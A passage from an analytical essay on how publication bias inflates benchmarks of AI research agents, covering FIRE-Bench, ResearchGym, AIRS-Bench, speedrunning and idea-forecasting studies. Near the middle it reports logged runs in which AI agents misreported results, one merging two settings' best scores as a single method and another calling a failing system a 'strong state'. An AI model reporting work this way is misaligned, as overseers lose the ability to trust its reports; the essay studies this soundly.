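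FIRE-Bench does address a related worry, that agents might lose points for valid discoveries the original paper didn't make. The unmatched claims were sorted into four groups, as contradictory, unrelated, too general, or a plausible alternative. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternatives, so FIRE-Bench concludes that its scoring rarely penalizes good work. But a language model did the initial sorting, and its instructions present the original paper's conclusion as the correct one, though the researchers reviewed its labels. None of the four groups is for claims that are right where the original paper is wrong, so a sound experiment that failed to replicate a finding would probably be labeled contradictory.

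The task on racial bias in medicine may contain such a case. Its source, *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. One agent gave GPT-3.5 the records of 100 patients, each with five different race labels, and found no significant difference in predicted cost or length of stay. About 80% of the paired predictions were identical. Wang and colleagues count a null conclusion like this as an error. They say agents skipped a necessary control, because the original design removes all racial cues from the records before adding a race label.

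That explanation doesn't fit this run, in which the agent reported that it had redacted racial cues. Its null result is weak for another reason, since only 182 of the 500 responses were usable. Still, a null result would not be absurd, because *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes several studies that found little or no racial bias, although they measured other outcomes, such as diagnostic accuracy. The answer key also differs from the finding in Yang and colleagues' abstract, which is about predicted costs and hospital stays. In their error analysis, Wang and colleagues give the correct conclusion as a link between demographic attributes and recommendations for more expensive procedures.

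The scores on this task are also unusual. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 each scored zero in all three runs, while OpenHands with o4-mini, the weakest agent overall, had the highest average, 34.2. A wrong target could reverse the ranking like this, but so could chance, with three runs per agent.

In another task, the limit on model calls makes the original finding hard to test. A 2024 paper found that language models cannot reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. On a set of school math problems, for example, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. The agents could make only 300 calls to each model, so one of them tested 30 problems per dataset. With a sample that small, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about eight points, so a drop of 1.2 points is far too small to detect.

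The same agent reported that self-correction raised GPT-4o's math accuracy from 63% to 97%. The paper's tree lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama models, so the published conclusion may not apply to GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 started at 83% in the same experiment, and a stronger model should not start 20 points lower. Perhaps the agent's code misread GPT-4o's first answers and the second round only fixed their format. If so, self-correction did not improve GPT-4o's math, and the agent's claim was wrong. A rerun with GPT-4o and a larger sample would settle the question.

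Most of the contradictions are probably still the agents' own mistakes. A faulty target can't explain why the same agent recovers a finding in one run and misses it completely in the next. If a target were plainly false, one might also expect all four agents to average below 20 on it, but that didn't happen on any core task. This suggests that wrong targets are a minority, but only reruns could show how many there are.

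The same caution applies to diagnosing where agents fail. Wang and colleagues trace 73.6% of errors to planning and only 3.0% to writing code. Planning errors include "method deviation", or using a different method from the original researchers. Skipping a needed control or drifting to another question is a real failure, but a different method is not necessarily worse.

### The case for recovery, and the objection

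Wang and colleagues defend their design by comparing it with the alternatives. In a summary for general readers, they note that confirming an agent's new findings can take expert panels or laboratory work. Some tests avoid this by having a language model grade a complete paper, but the model's judgment of scientific validity is hard to trust. Others score the agent on a single measure, such as a model's accuracy, which reveals little about how the agent reasoned. Replication tests check results against known answers but give the agent the method. FIRE-Bench also uses known answers but doesn't provide the method, so an agent has to plan, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.

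The design is also practical. Language model experiments are cheap and quick, and most runs finished within an hour. Comparing individual claims shows which part of a finding the agent missed, and the logs can then show at what stage it went wrong. The method also scales. Wang and colleagues have already built trees for 60 more papers, and they hope eventually to have thousands of tasks for training agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good answers.

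*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), a benchmark covering ten scientific fields, argues the opposite. It names FIRE-Bench among several tests that fix the answer in advance and therefore measure "recovery rather than discovery". Graders using such tests cannot easily credit a well-supported claim that the source paper never made. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* instead gives the agent data and a neutral goal, then grades how well the agent supports whatever it claims. A null result can earn as much as a positive one if the evidence is equally good. Fully matching a finding from the source study earns a bonus of only 5 points out of 100, and at most two findings count.

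Under this approach, four agents built on the same language model earned about 80% of the points for keeping a traceable chain of evidence, but only 11% to 16% of the points for control tests, such as checking whether their analysis would also find a pattern in data without one. An answer key can hide this weakness, because an agent can recover a published finding without running that check when the pattern is real. When there is no pattern to find, skipping the check would lead to false claims.

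*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* is still subject to selection. Before admitting a study, its builders must reproduce at least two of its main results from the data the agent will receive. This requirement keeps out findings that nobody can reproduce, so the benchmark handles the problem of wrong targets much better than FIRE-Bench does. It also guarantees that every dataset contains something to find. An agent may report a null result without penalty, but it is never given data that competent people have searched without finding anything.

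As the objection says, FIRE-Bench measures recovery. This is still worth measuring, because an agent that can't design a sound experiment for a question with a known answer will have the same trouble with an open one. FIRE-Bench provides fairly good evidence that agents in 2025 often couldn't design sound experiments.

### What the scores say about s, π and f

FIRE-Bench comes closest to measuring s, the success rate on proven targets. But F1 gives partial credit, so a score of 46.7 does not mean that s is 0.467. To estimate s, Wang and colleagues would have to set a threshold for success and count the runs that reach it.

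The scores contain no information about π, the base rate of viable directions, because the selection procedure sets it close to 1 and the agent never has to choose a question.

Precision falls when an agent makes wrong claims, but only on questions that have a publishable answer, so it doesn't measure f, the rate of false claims on dead ends. An agent that reported an effect whenever it was asked about one would be wrong on every dead end, but it would do well on whether premise order matters, whether the position of the right option affects multiple-choice answers, and whether small changes in a prompt's format alter accuracy.

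A few tasks do catch this habit. In the self-correction task, an agent that assumes the technique works contradicts the paper. Another source paper found that asking models to reason step by step does not teach them a general method for solving planning problems. Average scores ranged from 13.3 to 42.6 on the first task and from 56.3 to 77.4 on the second, which is too little evidence to estimate f. Both null results are also unusual, because researchers had high hopes for the techniques and their failure was news. The wording of the planning question also contains a hint, since it raises the possibility that the benefits are only "superficial".

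The lack of ordinary null results would matter more if developers trained agents on tasks like these, as Wang and colleagues propose. Almost every task would reward an agent for finding an effect, so it would rarely earn a reward for concluding, after a careful search, that there was none.

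## Tasks that withhold a method already known to work

FIRE-Bench requires agents to reach a finding, while other tests require them to beat an existing method or reach the best published score on a problem. In these tests too, a paper has already shown that this can be done. The agent has more freedom than on FIRE-Bench because any method that raises the score counts. It can spend hours on an idea that will never work, but it never gets a problem on which every idea fails.

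### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) bases its five tasks on papers chosen from 1,387 that leading conferences had selected in 2025 for talks or special mention. GPT-5 extracted the details of each paper, and automatic filters removed papers that had no experiments, lacked public code and data, or needed more than modest computing power. People then chose five of the remaining 90. The tasks cover continual learning (teaching a model new categories without losing the old ones), splitting materials-science text into units a model can read, matching images with captions, explaining predictions about time series, and reinforcement learning from generated experience.

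Garikaparthi and colleagues also dropped some papers whose method beat the baseline by only one or two points, because these left too little room for improvement. Such papers are the closest in the pool to null targets, since an agent that found no gain would have been nearly right. But the group kept the continual learning and text-splitting tasks, where the published gains are between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

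Each ResearchGym task includes the paper's datasets, scoring scripts and baseline code, but not the paper's own method. It also includes a results table with an empty row for the agent's method. Before finalizing the tasks, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the paper's method back and confirmed that it came close to the published scores, so a false target can't explain an agent's failure to beat the baseline. FIRE-Bench reports no such reruns, so its targets are less certain.

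Removing every trace of the method was harder. The winning method for continual learning is a variant of LoRA, which adapts a large model by training only a small number of added weights. Ordinary LoRA stayed in the baseline code, and Garikaparthi and colleagues acknowledge that it might steer agents toward similar ideas. In more than 20 runs on this task, every method the agents proposed combined LoRA with a penalty for changing weights that earlier categories depended on. None of these methods was the published variant, but the baseline code had led the agents to the right family of methods.

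The main agent used GPT-5 and attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the baseline in one of 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to another dataset or setting.

The one success came on the time series task, which has two measures. On the first, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. On the second, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement, which matches the average of the 31% gain on the first measure and the 8% loss on the second. If they had required a gain on both measures, the agent would have had no success.

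Other figures overstate the agent's performance. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide each score by the published method's score. On this scale, the best continual learning run scored 0.94, while resubmitting the baseline would have scored about 0.99.

### Giving the agent the winning idea

An agent can fail on such a task because it never thinks of a good method or because it can't make one work. To tell these causes apart, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent a short description of the published method's central idea, without code or settings. On continual learning, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 80.4% in its best run without the hint and 86.8% for the baseline. On reinforcement learning, it described the idea correctly in its plan, but its program never generated the experience the method depends on. It ended with an average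 return of 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limits these agents more than ideas do. The evidence is thin, with little more than one hinted run per task, and one result suggests the opposite. On the text-splitting task, the hinted run reached 0.83 of the published score, while the best of three ordinary runs reached 0.49. Without the hint, the agents always wrote rules for recognizing chemical terms, whereas the published method was to collect thousands of documents and train a model on them.

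If these agents fail mainly because they carry out experiments poorly, dead ends explain few of their failures, since they would also have failed on most viable directions. Dead ends would explain more failures as agents get better at carrying out experiments, because success would depend more on which ideas they pick.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested two commercial agents with twice the time and budget. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43.2% of the sub-tasks and Codex with GPT-5.2 completed 62.6%, but neither matched the published method on any main sub-task. All these scores date from February 2026.

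### AIRS-Bench

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a problem, a dataset and the scoring script, and the agent has to write code that trains a model and makes predictions. The benchmark doesn't provide baseline code, the best published score or the method that achieved it. The 20 tasks come from 17 papers, and most concern language, molecules or forecasting.

Lupidi and colleagues built about 100 tasks from public leaderboards, then cut them to 20 to save computing time. They chose the 20 so that each agent's average score would stay close to its average on the full set, and the two averages differ by at most 0.02. Nobody has a similar comparison for an earlier filter, which required each problem to have a state-of-the-art result published between 2020 and 2025.

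Someone reached each leaderboard score, but an agent may not be able to match it with the resources provided. In AIRS-Bench, the agents had one GPU for 24 hours, and the pretrained models stored for them dated from 2021 or earlier. One task consists of school math problems, and its best published score, 94.2%, comes from a paper about large language models. An agent may have had no practical way to match that. Some AIRS-Bench tasks could therefore be accidental dead ends, but nobody has identified them, and an agent would get no credit for recognizing one.

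Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of language model and search method on 20 tasks, running each combination at least ten times per task. At least one of the 140 or more runs beat the best published result on four tasks, and none matched it on the other 16. They report that only 1.58% of results beat the published best, so a lab that ran one agent once on each task should expect far fewer than four wins.

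The wins are also partly due to easy targets. One task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the best published accuracy, 90.5%, came from a single standard model. The agent trained two and combined their outputs, which raised accuracy to 93.1%. On a forecasting task with ride-share data, the best published result came from a general model that had never been trained on that dataset. An agent trained a small network on it and reduced the average error from 1.185 to 1.153. Both are sound engineering, but neither requires an unusual choice of direction. The baselines that McGreivy and Hakim examined were weak in a similar way.

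These results also date from February 2026, and the models tested were already old or small by then. They included GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open models. The best agent averaged 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the worst run on a task and 1 is the best published result.

### What the winning change is worth

The clearest comparison between agents that know the winning change and agents that don't comes from a benchmark built on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, through 21 successive records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the steps between records into 19 tasks, leaving out one step whose gain came entirely from a software upgrade.

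In each task, the agent gets the training script of one record and has to make it faster. Its score is the share of the next record's speed-up that it recovers:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record was ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent that gets the time down to 9.5 minutes recovers 25% of the speed-up. The agent doesn't have to make the same change as the record holder.

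Zhao and colleagues ran the tasks with no hint and with three kinds of hint: pseudocode (a simplified outline of the new code), a description of the change in ordinary language, and a miniature research paper presenting the change. The table gives the results for o3-mini, which generally made the best use of hints. The ranges cover five search methods.

| What the agent received | Share of the speed-up recovered |
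|---|---|
| No hint | 20% at most, for every model tested |
| Description in ordinary language | 16% to 26% |
| Miniature paper | 12% to 25% |
| Pseudocode | 40% to 43% |
| All three hints | 24% to 46% |

The ordinary-language description identifies the change that worked, but it seems to have barely helped o3-mini. Pseudocode, which also shows how to make the change, at least doubled the result. As in ResearchGym, knowing the right direction helped the agent less than one might expect, because it often couldn't follow that direction without detailed instructions.

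DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint, it often left the script unchanged and lost nothing, whereas a single hint led it to attempt a complicated change that Zhao and colleagues suspect broke the code. It improved clearly only with combined hints, recovering 24% to 41% with all three.

The gap between the hinted and unhinted results measures the value of being told the winning change. It doesn't measure the value of knowing that such a change exists, because both groups start from scripts that somebody later made faster. The people who set the records didn't know whether an improvement was possible, and some of them presumably spent weeks on changes that didn't increase speed. A fairer test of unhinted search would include scripts that capable people had tried and failed to improve.

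The starting scripts also help because each contains all the successful changes up to that point, so an agent that fails one task still starts the next from the human record. Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini without this advantage by having it build on its own code, with all three hints available. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up but only about 20% of the second, compared with 60% when it started the second from the human record. By the third step, it recovered nothing. Real research is closer to this version, since nobody replaces a researcher's flawed work with a correct version before the next step.

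The benchmark contains no failed human attempts. Zhao and colleagues built their tasks from the script, time, announcement and summary of changes that the competition provides for each record. They did count their agents' failures, classifying each attempt as a crash, an improvement or no improvement. The same count for the human competitors would show how often ideas for improving this script succeed.

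These scores are from 2025, for models such as o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some AI systems have since gone beyond reproducing old records and set new ones. For example, *Aster* (2026) reports that its own system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

### When the method is given

In replication tests, the agent doesn't have to choose a direction. In *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025), the agent receives a research paper and must write code that reproduces its results. Graders check the work against detailed criteria drawn from 20 papers. *EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2025) also builds its tasks from published papers and compares the agent's output with theirs.

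How such papers were selected matters less if the claim is about an agent's engineering ability. Suppose a lab wants an agent to implement methods that its researchers have already decided to use. Most of these will be published methods that work, so a test made from published methods resembles the job. The base rate of viable ideas doesn't affect the agent's task, because the researchers choose the ideas and the agent can implement even a bad one correctly.

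Some bias remains because a result well below the published one signals to the agent that it has probably made a mistake. The agent would have no such signal with an untested idea, so a replication score may overstate how reliably it can implement something new.

The table sets out how much each test gives away.

| Test | What the agent receives | What the source shows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | Problem, data and scoring script | Someone reached the published score, perhaps with better resources |
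| ResearchGym | Baseline code and scores, data and scoring script | A better method exists and works in the same setup |
| Speedrunning, no hint | The previous record's script | A faster script exists |
| Speedrunning, with hints | The script and an account of the winning change | This particular change works |
| PaperBench | The full paper | The method worked for the people who published it |

Selection does the most harm when people use these scores to support claims about an agent's ability to do research. Someone who says that an agent can improve on the state of the art usually means that it could make progress on an open problem, where nobody knows whether the baseline can be beaten with the available data and computing power. In ResearchGym and the Speedrunning Benchmark, the baseline is known to be beatable before the agent begins. Zhao and colleagues describe the ability to reproduce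 known results as necessary but not sufficient for a research agent.

### The reply from low scores

Inflation makes little difference to decisions made in early 2026, because the scores are so low. Nobody will hand a research program to an agent that beats the baseline in one run out of 15, and a lower true figure would not change that decision.

But a low s gives no information about π or f, and f matters more when s is low. Suppose an agent with the ResearchGym success rate of 1/15 is given 1,500 projects, of which 10% are viable. It gets ten real results from the 150 viable projects. If it makes false claims on 5% of the 1,350 dead ends, that adds about 68 false claims, and 13% of all its claims are true. If the rate is 30%, it makes 405 false claims, and only 2.4% of the total are true. Its score would be the same in both cases. For the earlier invented agent, with s = 0.5 and the same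 30% rate, 16% of claims were true.

Two runs logged in ResearchGym give some reason to worry about f. In one, on image and caption matching, Claude Code tested two settings, one good at finding captions for images and the other good at finding images for captions. Each was almost useless in the opposite direction. The agent reported the two good numbers together as the performance of a single method, and Garikaparthi and colleagues threw out the result when they checked it. In the failed reinforcement learning run, the GPT-5 agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when its average return was about 17. These runs can't be used to estimate f because the problems had a real solution, but they show that an agent can report success when it has none. A lab working on an open problem would have no published result to check such a report against.

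The estimate of s is very uncertain. One success in 15 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%, and three runs on each of five tasks give less information than 15 independent runs. ResearchGym's papers are also among the most highly rated at their conferences, so an agent might do better on more ordinary improvements.

The reply will also become weaker as models improve. If s rose tenfold, from 6.7% to 67%, and π stayed at 10%, the yield would rise from 0.7% to 6.7%, and the gap between s and the yield would widen from 6 percentage points to 60. With a score of 67%, a lab could be persuaded to let agents choose and run their own projects, and it would then need to know π and f.

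## Forecasting which research idea will win

If an agent could recognize dead ends before running experiments, a larger share of the directions it tried would work. Several groups have tested whether language models can judge ideas this way. Many of the test items come from published papers, so publication bias affects these tests too.

### Picking the winner of a published comparison

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, could predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas came from the same paper, because results in different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the ideas. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks,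 the researchers had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. To limit contamination, they required every test pair to include at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ends.

Without further training, GPT-4.1 picked the winning idea 51.9% of the time, even with a tool for searching older papers. Other models available at the time, such as o3, did about as well, which Wen and colleagues describe as chance. After training on the 6,000 labeled pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77%.

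Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to predict the better idea in 45 pairs about language models, with five people judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could be due to luck. Choosing the best researcher on each topic in hindsight raises the human score to 60%.

Neither the researchers nor the untrained models had studied the labeled pairs, so the system evidently learned something from them that ordinary reading doesn't provide. It may have learned which kinds of ideas work or which kinds of comparisons people publish.

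### Signs of the proposed method

Published methods usually beat their baselines, as in the fluid mechanics articles that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed. A model could therefore do well on Wen and colleagues' test by working out which idea the paper proposed. If about two-thirds of the pairs include the paper's own method, and that method wins 90% of its comparisons, a model that always picks it and guesses on the rest would be 77% accurate.

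Papers describe their own methods at length and their baselines briefly, so the level of detail could reveal which idea is new. Wen and colleagues therefore summarized each baseline from the paper that introduced it, and they removed dates. The content may still reveal the newer idea, since an idea that fixes a weakness in the other probably came later. GPT-4.1's training data probably also covered many of the baselines, so an idea unfamiliar to the model would more likely be the new one.

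Their most relevant robustness check tested whether accuracy depended on recency. They divided the test pairs into those the newer idea won, those the older idea won, and those whose ideas appeared within three months of each other. Accuracy varied little between the groups. A system that always picked the newer idea would have been wrong on every pair that the older one won. But many of those pairs may compare two baselines, neither of which is the paper's proposed method. A system could pick the paper's own method whenever it recognized one, use real knowledge for the other pairs, and still pass this check.

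Other checks found that the system slightly preferred longer descriptions and that attaching the names of famous labs to the losing ideas had little effect. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest 500 features that distinguished the ideas their system favored from the rest, and they tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% where it had less. For 34 features, typically ones such as complexity or specialization, the second figure fell below 62%. Newly proposed methods are often more complex and more specialized than their baselines, so a system that looked for the proposed method would show this pattern. Wen and colleagues offer another explanation, that complicated ideas that fail are harder to predict.

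How the researchers chose the 289 features matters more, because they discarded any feature that marked the winner in more than 75% of pairs. If the paper's own method wins more often than that, this rule would remove a feature that identifies the proposed method.

Wen and colleagues also take GPT-3.5's score of only 53.7% after the same training as a sign that the pairs contain no trivial shortcut. The score counts against cues such as length, which an older model could learn too. It is weaker evidence that a model can't spot which idea is the paper's proposed method, because GPT-3.5's knowledge ends in September 2021 and it would not recognize many of the newer baselines.

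Together, these checks make it unlikely that the system simply picks the newer, longer or more prestigious idea, but they don't show how much of its 77% accuracy comes from recognizing the proposed method. Wen and colleagues do not separately report accuracy for pairs in which a paper's own method lost to a baseline, which would be the obvious check. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the system relies on spurious features.

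### Thirty-three unpublished ideas

Wen and colleagues also tried the system on ideas from a separate study in which researchers carried out unpublished proposals for prompting language models. They paired each idea with its baseline and dropped ties, which left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6%.

The standard error of that figure is √(0.636 × 0.364 / 33), or about 8.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 80%, which includes both 50% and 77%. If the system's true accuracy were still 77%, it would get 21 or fewer pairs right about 6% of the time, while coin flips would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time.

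Publication bias could explain a drop from 77%. Unpublished ideas include failures that publication would filter out, so the new idea wins less often and a system that favors new ideas loses accuracy. But the unpublished ideas may also be harder to judge. They all concern language models, and the system scored 64.4% on the 45 published pairs about language models, almost the same as on the unpublished ones. Wen and colleagues call those 45 pairs a challenging subset, so their difficulty complicates this comparison too. Both samples are too small to separate the effects of publication bias, difficulty and chance.

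Wen and colleagues don't say how many of the 33 new ideas beat their baselines, and that figure would help more than a narrower interval. If 21 did, always picking the new idea would match the system's accuracy, as would always picking the baseline if 21 lost. A breakdown of the system's answers would show whether it ever correctly advised against a new idea.

### Pairs from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards for language tasks. The two ideas in a pair can come from different papers. When a leaderboard entry cited a paper that had only rerun an existing method, Mule and colleagues looked for the paper that introduced the method. Most ideas in their data were therefore methods that some paper had proposed as its own, so the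 cue in Wen and colleagues' pairs is weaker here. After training on these comparisons, the small model Qwen3-8B reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

Leaderboards also strengthen selection because every entry is a result that someone thought worth reporting, so ideas that failed outright rarely appear. Scores rise over time, partly because beating the current best helps a paper get published, so an idea's age is a clue to its rank. On the easiest pairs, where the gap in scores is widest, nearly all the trained models did much better when the newer idea had won. Mule and colleagues suspect that this reflects an imbalance in the data and argue that newer ideas are often stronger. One version was trained to output reasons for its choices, and these sometimes included an idea being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

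Performance fell on 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The main trained versions of Qwen3 scored between 45.7% and 49.1%, about the same as GPT-5. Random answers would score about 25%, because a model must choose the right idea twice, once with the descriptions in each order. The new set includes near ties, which the original test set leaves out, so the fall alone doesn't show that the models had relied on a cue.

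Wen and colleagues score answers the same way, so untrained GPT-4.1 may be more skilled than they concluded from its 51.9% on their test.

Mule and colleagues also tested their models on pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues. The best version scored 67.5%, although it had trained on leaderboard pairs. This is fairly good evidence that something it learned carries over between the two datasets, but a preference for newer ideas would carry over just as well as an understanding of what makes a method work.

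### Why a winner may not be worth running

Every pair in these tests has a winner, because the builders remove ties. If neither idea works, one will probably still score a fraction higher, and a model that picks it gets full credit. Suppose a lab has 20 ideas, of which two are viable. A perfect ranking would put those two first, but the lab couldn't tell from the ranking that it should stop after the second. The ranking would look much the same if none of the 20 were viable.

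A pair that compares a new idea with an existing baseline is closer to the lab's question, because predicting that the baseline will win amounts to advising against pursuing the new idea. In published pairs, though, the new idea usually wins, so a model that always picked it would lose few points.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the score itself. They started with middling programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to these programs, with instructions to make the score worse in half the cases. Five current models then predicted the result of each change from the idea, the code and the previous score.

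Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variance in the outcomes. All five models underestimated both large gains and large losses. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of about 1.2 on average. When the true change was near zero, the average prediction was also near zero. The models' predictions were therefore cautious, with no general bias toward success.

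This test includes failures with measured outcomes, which the published pairs mostly lack. But Bansal and colleagues created many of the failures on purpose. They describe the harmful changes as plausible, good-faith proposals, yet a model may still have recognized that some were meant to fail. The starting programs also left obvious room for improvement. Predicting the effects of small changes to a competition entry is probably easier than predicting whether a new research direction is viable.

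### Proposals that reviewers thought weak

ICLR publishes submissions and reviews for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers can study proposals that a test built from accepted work would leave out. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept 1,099 of 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026. They used a language model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, then asked 12 models whether each plan was sound.

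Ho and colleagues labeled the proposals using reviewers' soundness scores, which are separate from the decision to accept or reject a paper. They counted an average of 3 or more as sound and 2 or less as unsound, and dropped everything in between. They also dropped papers on which the reviewers disagreed strongly.

These labels describe the quality of a study, so they don't show whether its idea worked. A careful test of an idea that fails should still count as sound. The reviewers had also read the complete papers, so good results may have made a plan look better to them. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, with one researcher per proposal.

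The table gives averages across the 12 models. The harsher prompt told them to rate a proposal as unsound unless the evidence for it was clear.

| Prompt and source of labels | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reviewers' scores | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Harsher, reviewers' scores | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| Standard, researchers' judgments | 91.1% | 64.8% |
| Harsher, researchers' judgments | 32.5% | 15.0% |

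Ho and colleagues describe the results with the standard prompt as an optimism bias. The harsher prompt removes most of this optimism but doesn't make the models much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Using the reviewers' labels, the gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 17.8 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16.3 with the harsher one. The models mostly became less willing to approve anything, and GPT-5.4 approved none of the 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, approving 66.4% of the sound proposals and 27.8% of the unsound ones with the harsher prompt, a much wider gap than it had with the standard prompt.

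Such small gaps are not much help to a lab that wants to filter its ideas. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were sound, the average model with the standard prompt would approve 92 sound proposals and 666 unsound ones, so the share of sound proposals would rise from 10% to only 12%. With the harsher prompt, it would approve 36 sound proposals and 179 unsound ones. The share would reach 17%, but the lab would have rejected 64 sound proposals. The filter would do even less to remove dead ends that come with a good experimental plan. These mistaken approvals differ from the false success rate f, which covers claims made after an experiment.

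The researchers who judged without results were stricter than the reviewers. Ho and colleagues' percentages imply that the two sets of labels agree on 260 of the 327 proposals. In 50 of the 67 disagreements, the researcher called the plan unsound while the reviewers' scores marked it as sound. Perhaps good results had swayed the reviewers, or perhaps the extracted plans lacked details that would have reassured the researchers. Using the proposal-only labels lowers the models' rate of mistaken approvals on these 327 proposals only from 65.3% to 64.8%, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the models' leniency.

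The models have difficulty with subtler flaws but detect obvious errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

### Do models inherit optimism from published work?

Lee's conjecture that models learn optimism from a mostly positive literature would predict this kind of leniency. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about the natural sciences, that a body of text filtered for successful conclusions cannot teach a model how and when to abandon a hypothesis. They cite a simulation study in which language models extended known results but failed to notice anomalies that should have made them give up an earlier hypothesis. That failure fits their argument but doesn't show that the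 training text caused it.

The largest study of what models propose supports the same conclusion. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew research questions from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked 26 models for hypotheses. They counted null hypotheses, such as the claim that a treatment has no effect. The scientists who wrote the preprints rarely proposed these, and every model proposed them even less often. Even systems that could search the web seldom proposed them.

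Bao and colleagues think models propose few null hypotheses mainly because null results are scarce in the published work that models train on, which they consider the simplest explanation. They don't test this by changing the training data. The questions also came from papers whose authors mostly expected to find an effect, so the background given to the models may have pointed toward one. A model can propose an effect while giving it a low probability, so proposing few null hypotheses is different from predicting that experiments will succeed. The study also leaves out arXiv, the preprint site that hosts most machine learning papers.

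Ho and colleagues compared two versions of one model family, Qwen3.5, one with the later stage of training that teaches a model to be helpful and one without it. The two approved 80.8% and 81.0% of unsound proposals. In that family, at least, the leniency was already present after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, although people often blame the later stage. This is consistent with Lee's explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the collection contains far more than research papers and the comparison can't identify which part matters.

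Other evidence counts against the idea that models generally predict that research will succeed. Changing the prompt made Ho and colleagues' models reject most proposals, and the newer models that Bansal and colleagues tested showed no bias toward success when predicting scores. A model may approve a well-written plan because nothing in it looks wrong, without predicting how the experiment will turn out. The optimism in SoundnessBench may depend largely on how the question is phrased.

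A direct test would change the training text and keep everything else the same. In the nearest example Lee cites, a 2025 chemistry study, Toniato and colleagues added failed reactions to a language model's training data and found that it predicted reactions more accurately. This shows that failures contain useful information, but not that their absence makes models optimistic about research. Lee also proposes two experiments but has run neither. One would give models records of successful trials only, which should make their forecasts worse if the conjecture is right. The other would check whether models make larger errors in fields with stronger publication bias. For machine learning, the cleanest direct test would train two copies of a model, adding a realistic share of failed projects to one copy's training data, and compare their forecasts on ideas with known outcomes. Both the added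 data and the comparison would require records of failed projects.

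## Records that count every attempt

A few teams have counted every idea they tried, including the failures. The share of attempts that worked is closer to the yield, πs, than to the base rate, π, because a good idea can fail if the code is bad, and a useless one can seem to work if a noisy measurement comes out well. If the successes are real, π for those directions is at least as high as that share.

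### Running everything a model proposes

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests research ideas without human help. A language model proposes a batch of ideas in ordinary language. The same model or another one writes the code for each idea, and the system runs the experiments and scores each one. In later rounds, the first model receives the earlier scores before it proposes more ideas.

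The models worked on two problems, each with a baseline program to improve. In pre-training, when a language model learns from a large body of text, they had to lower the validation loss from a baseline of 3.255. This loss measures how badly the language model predicts text it hasn't seen. In post-training, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks, they had to raise a small model's accuracy on math problems from a baseline of 48.0%. They could propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture.

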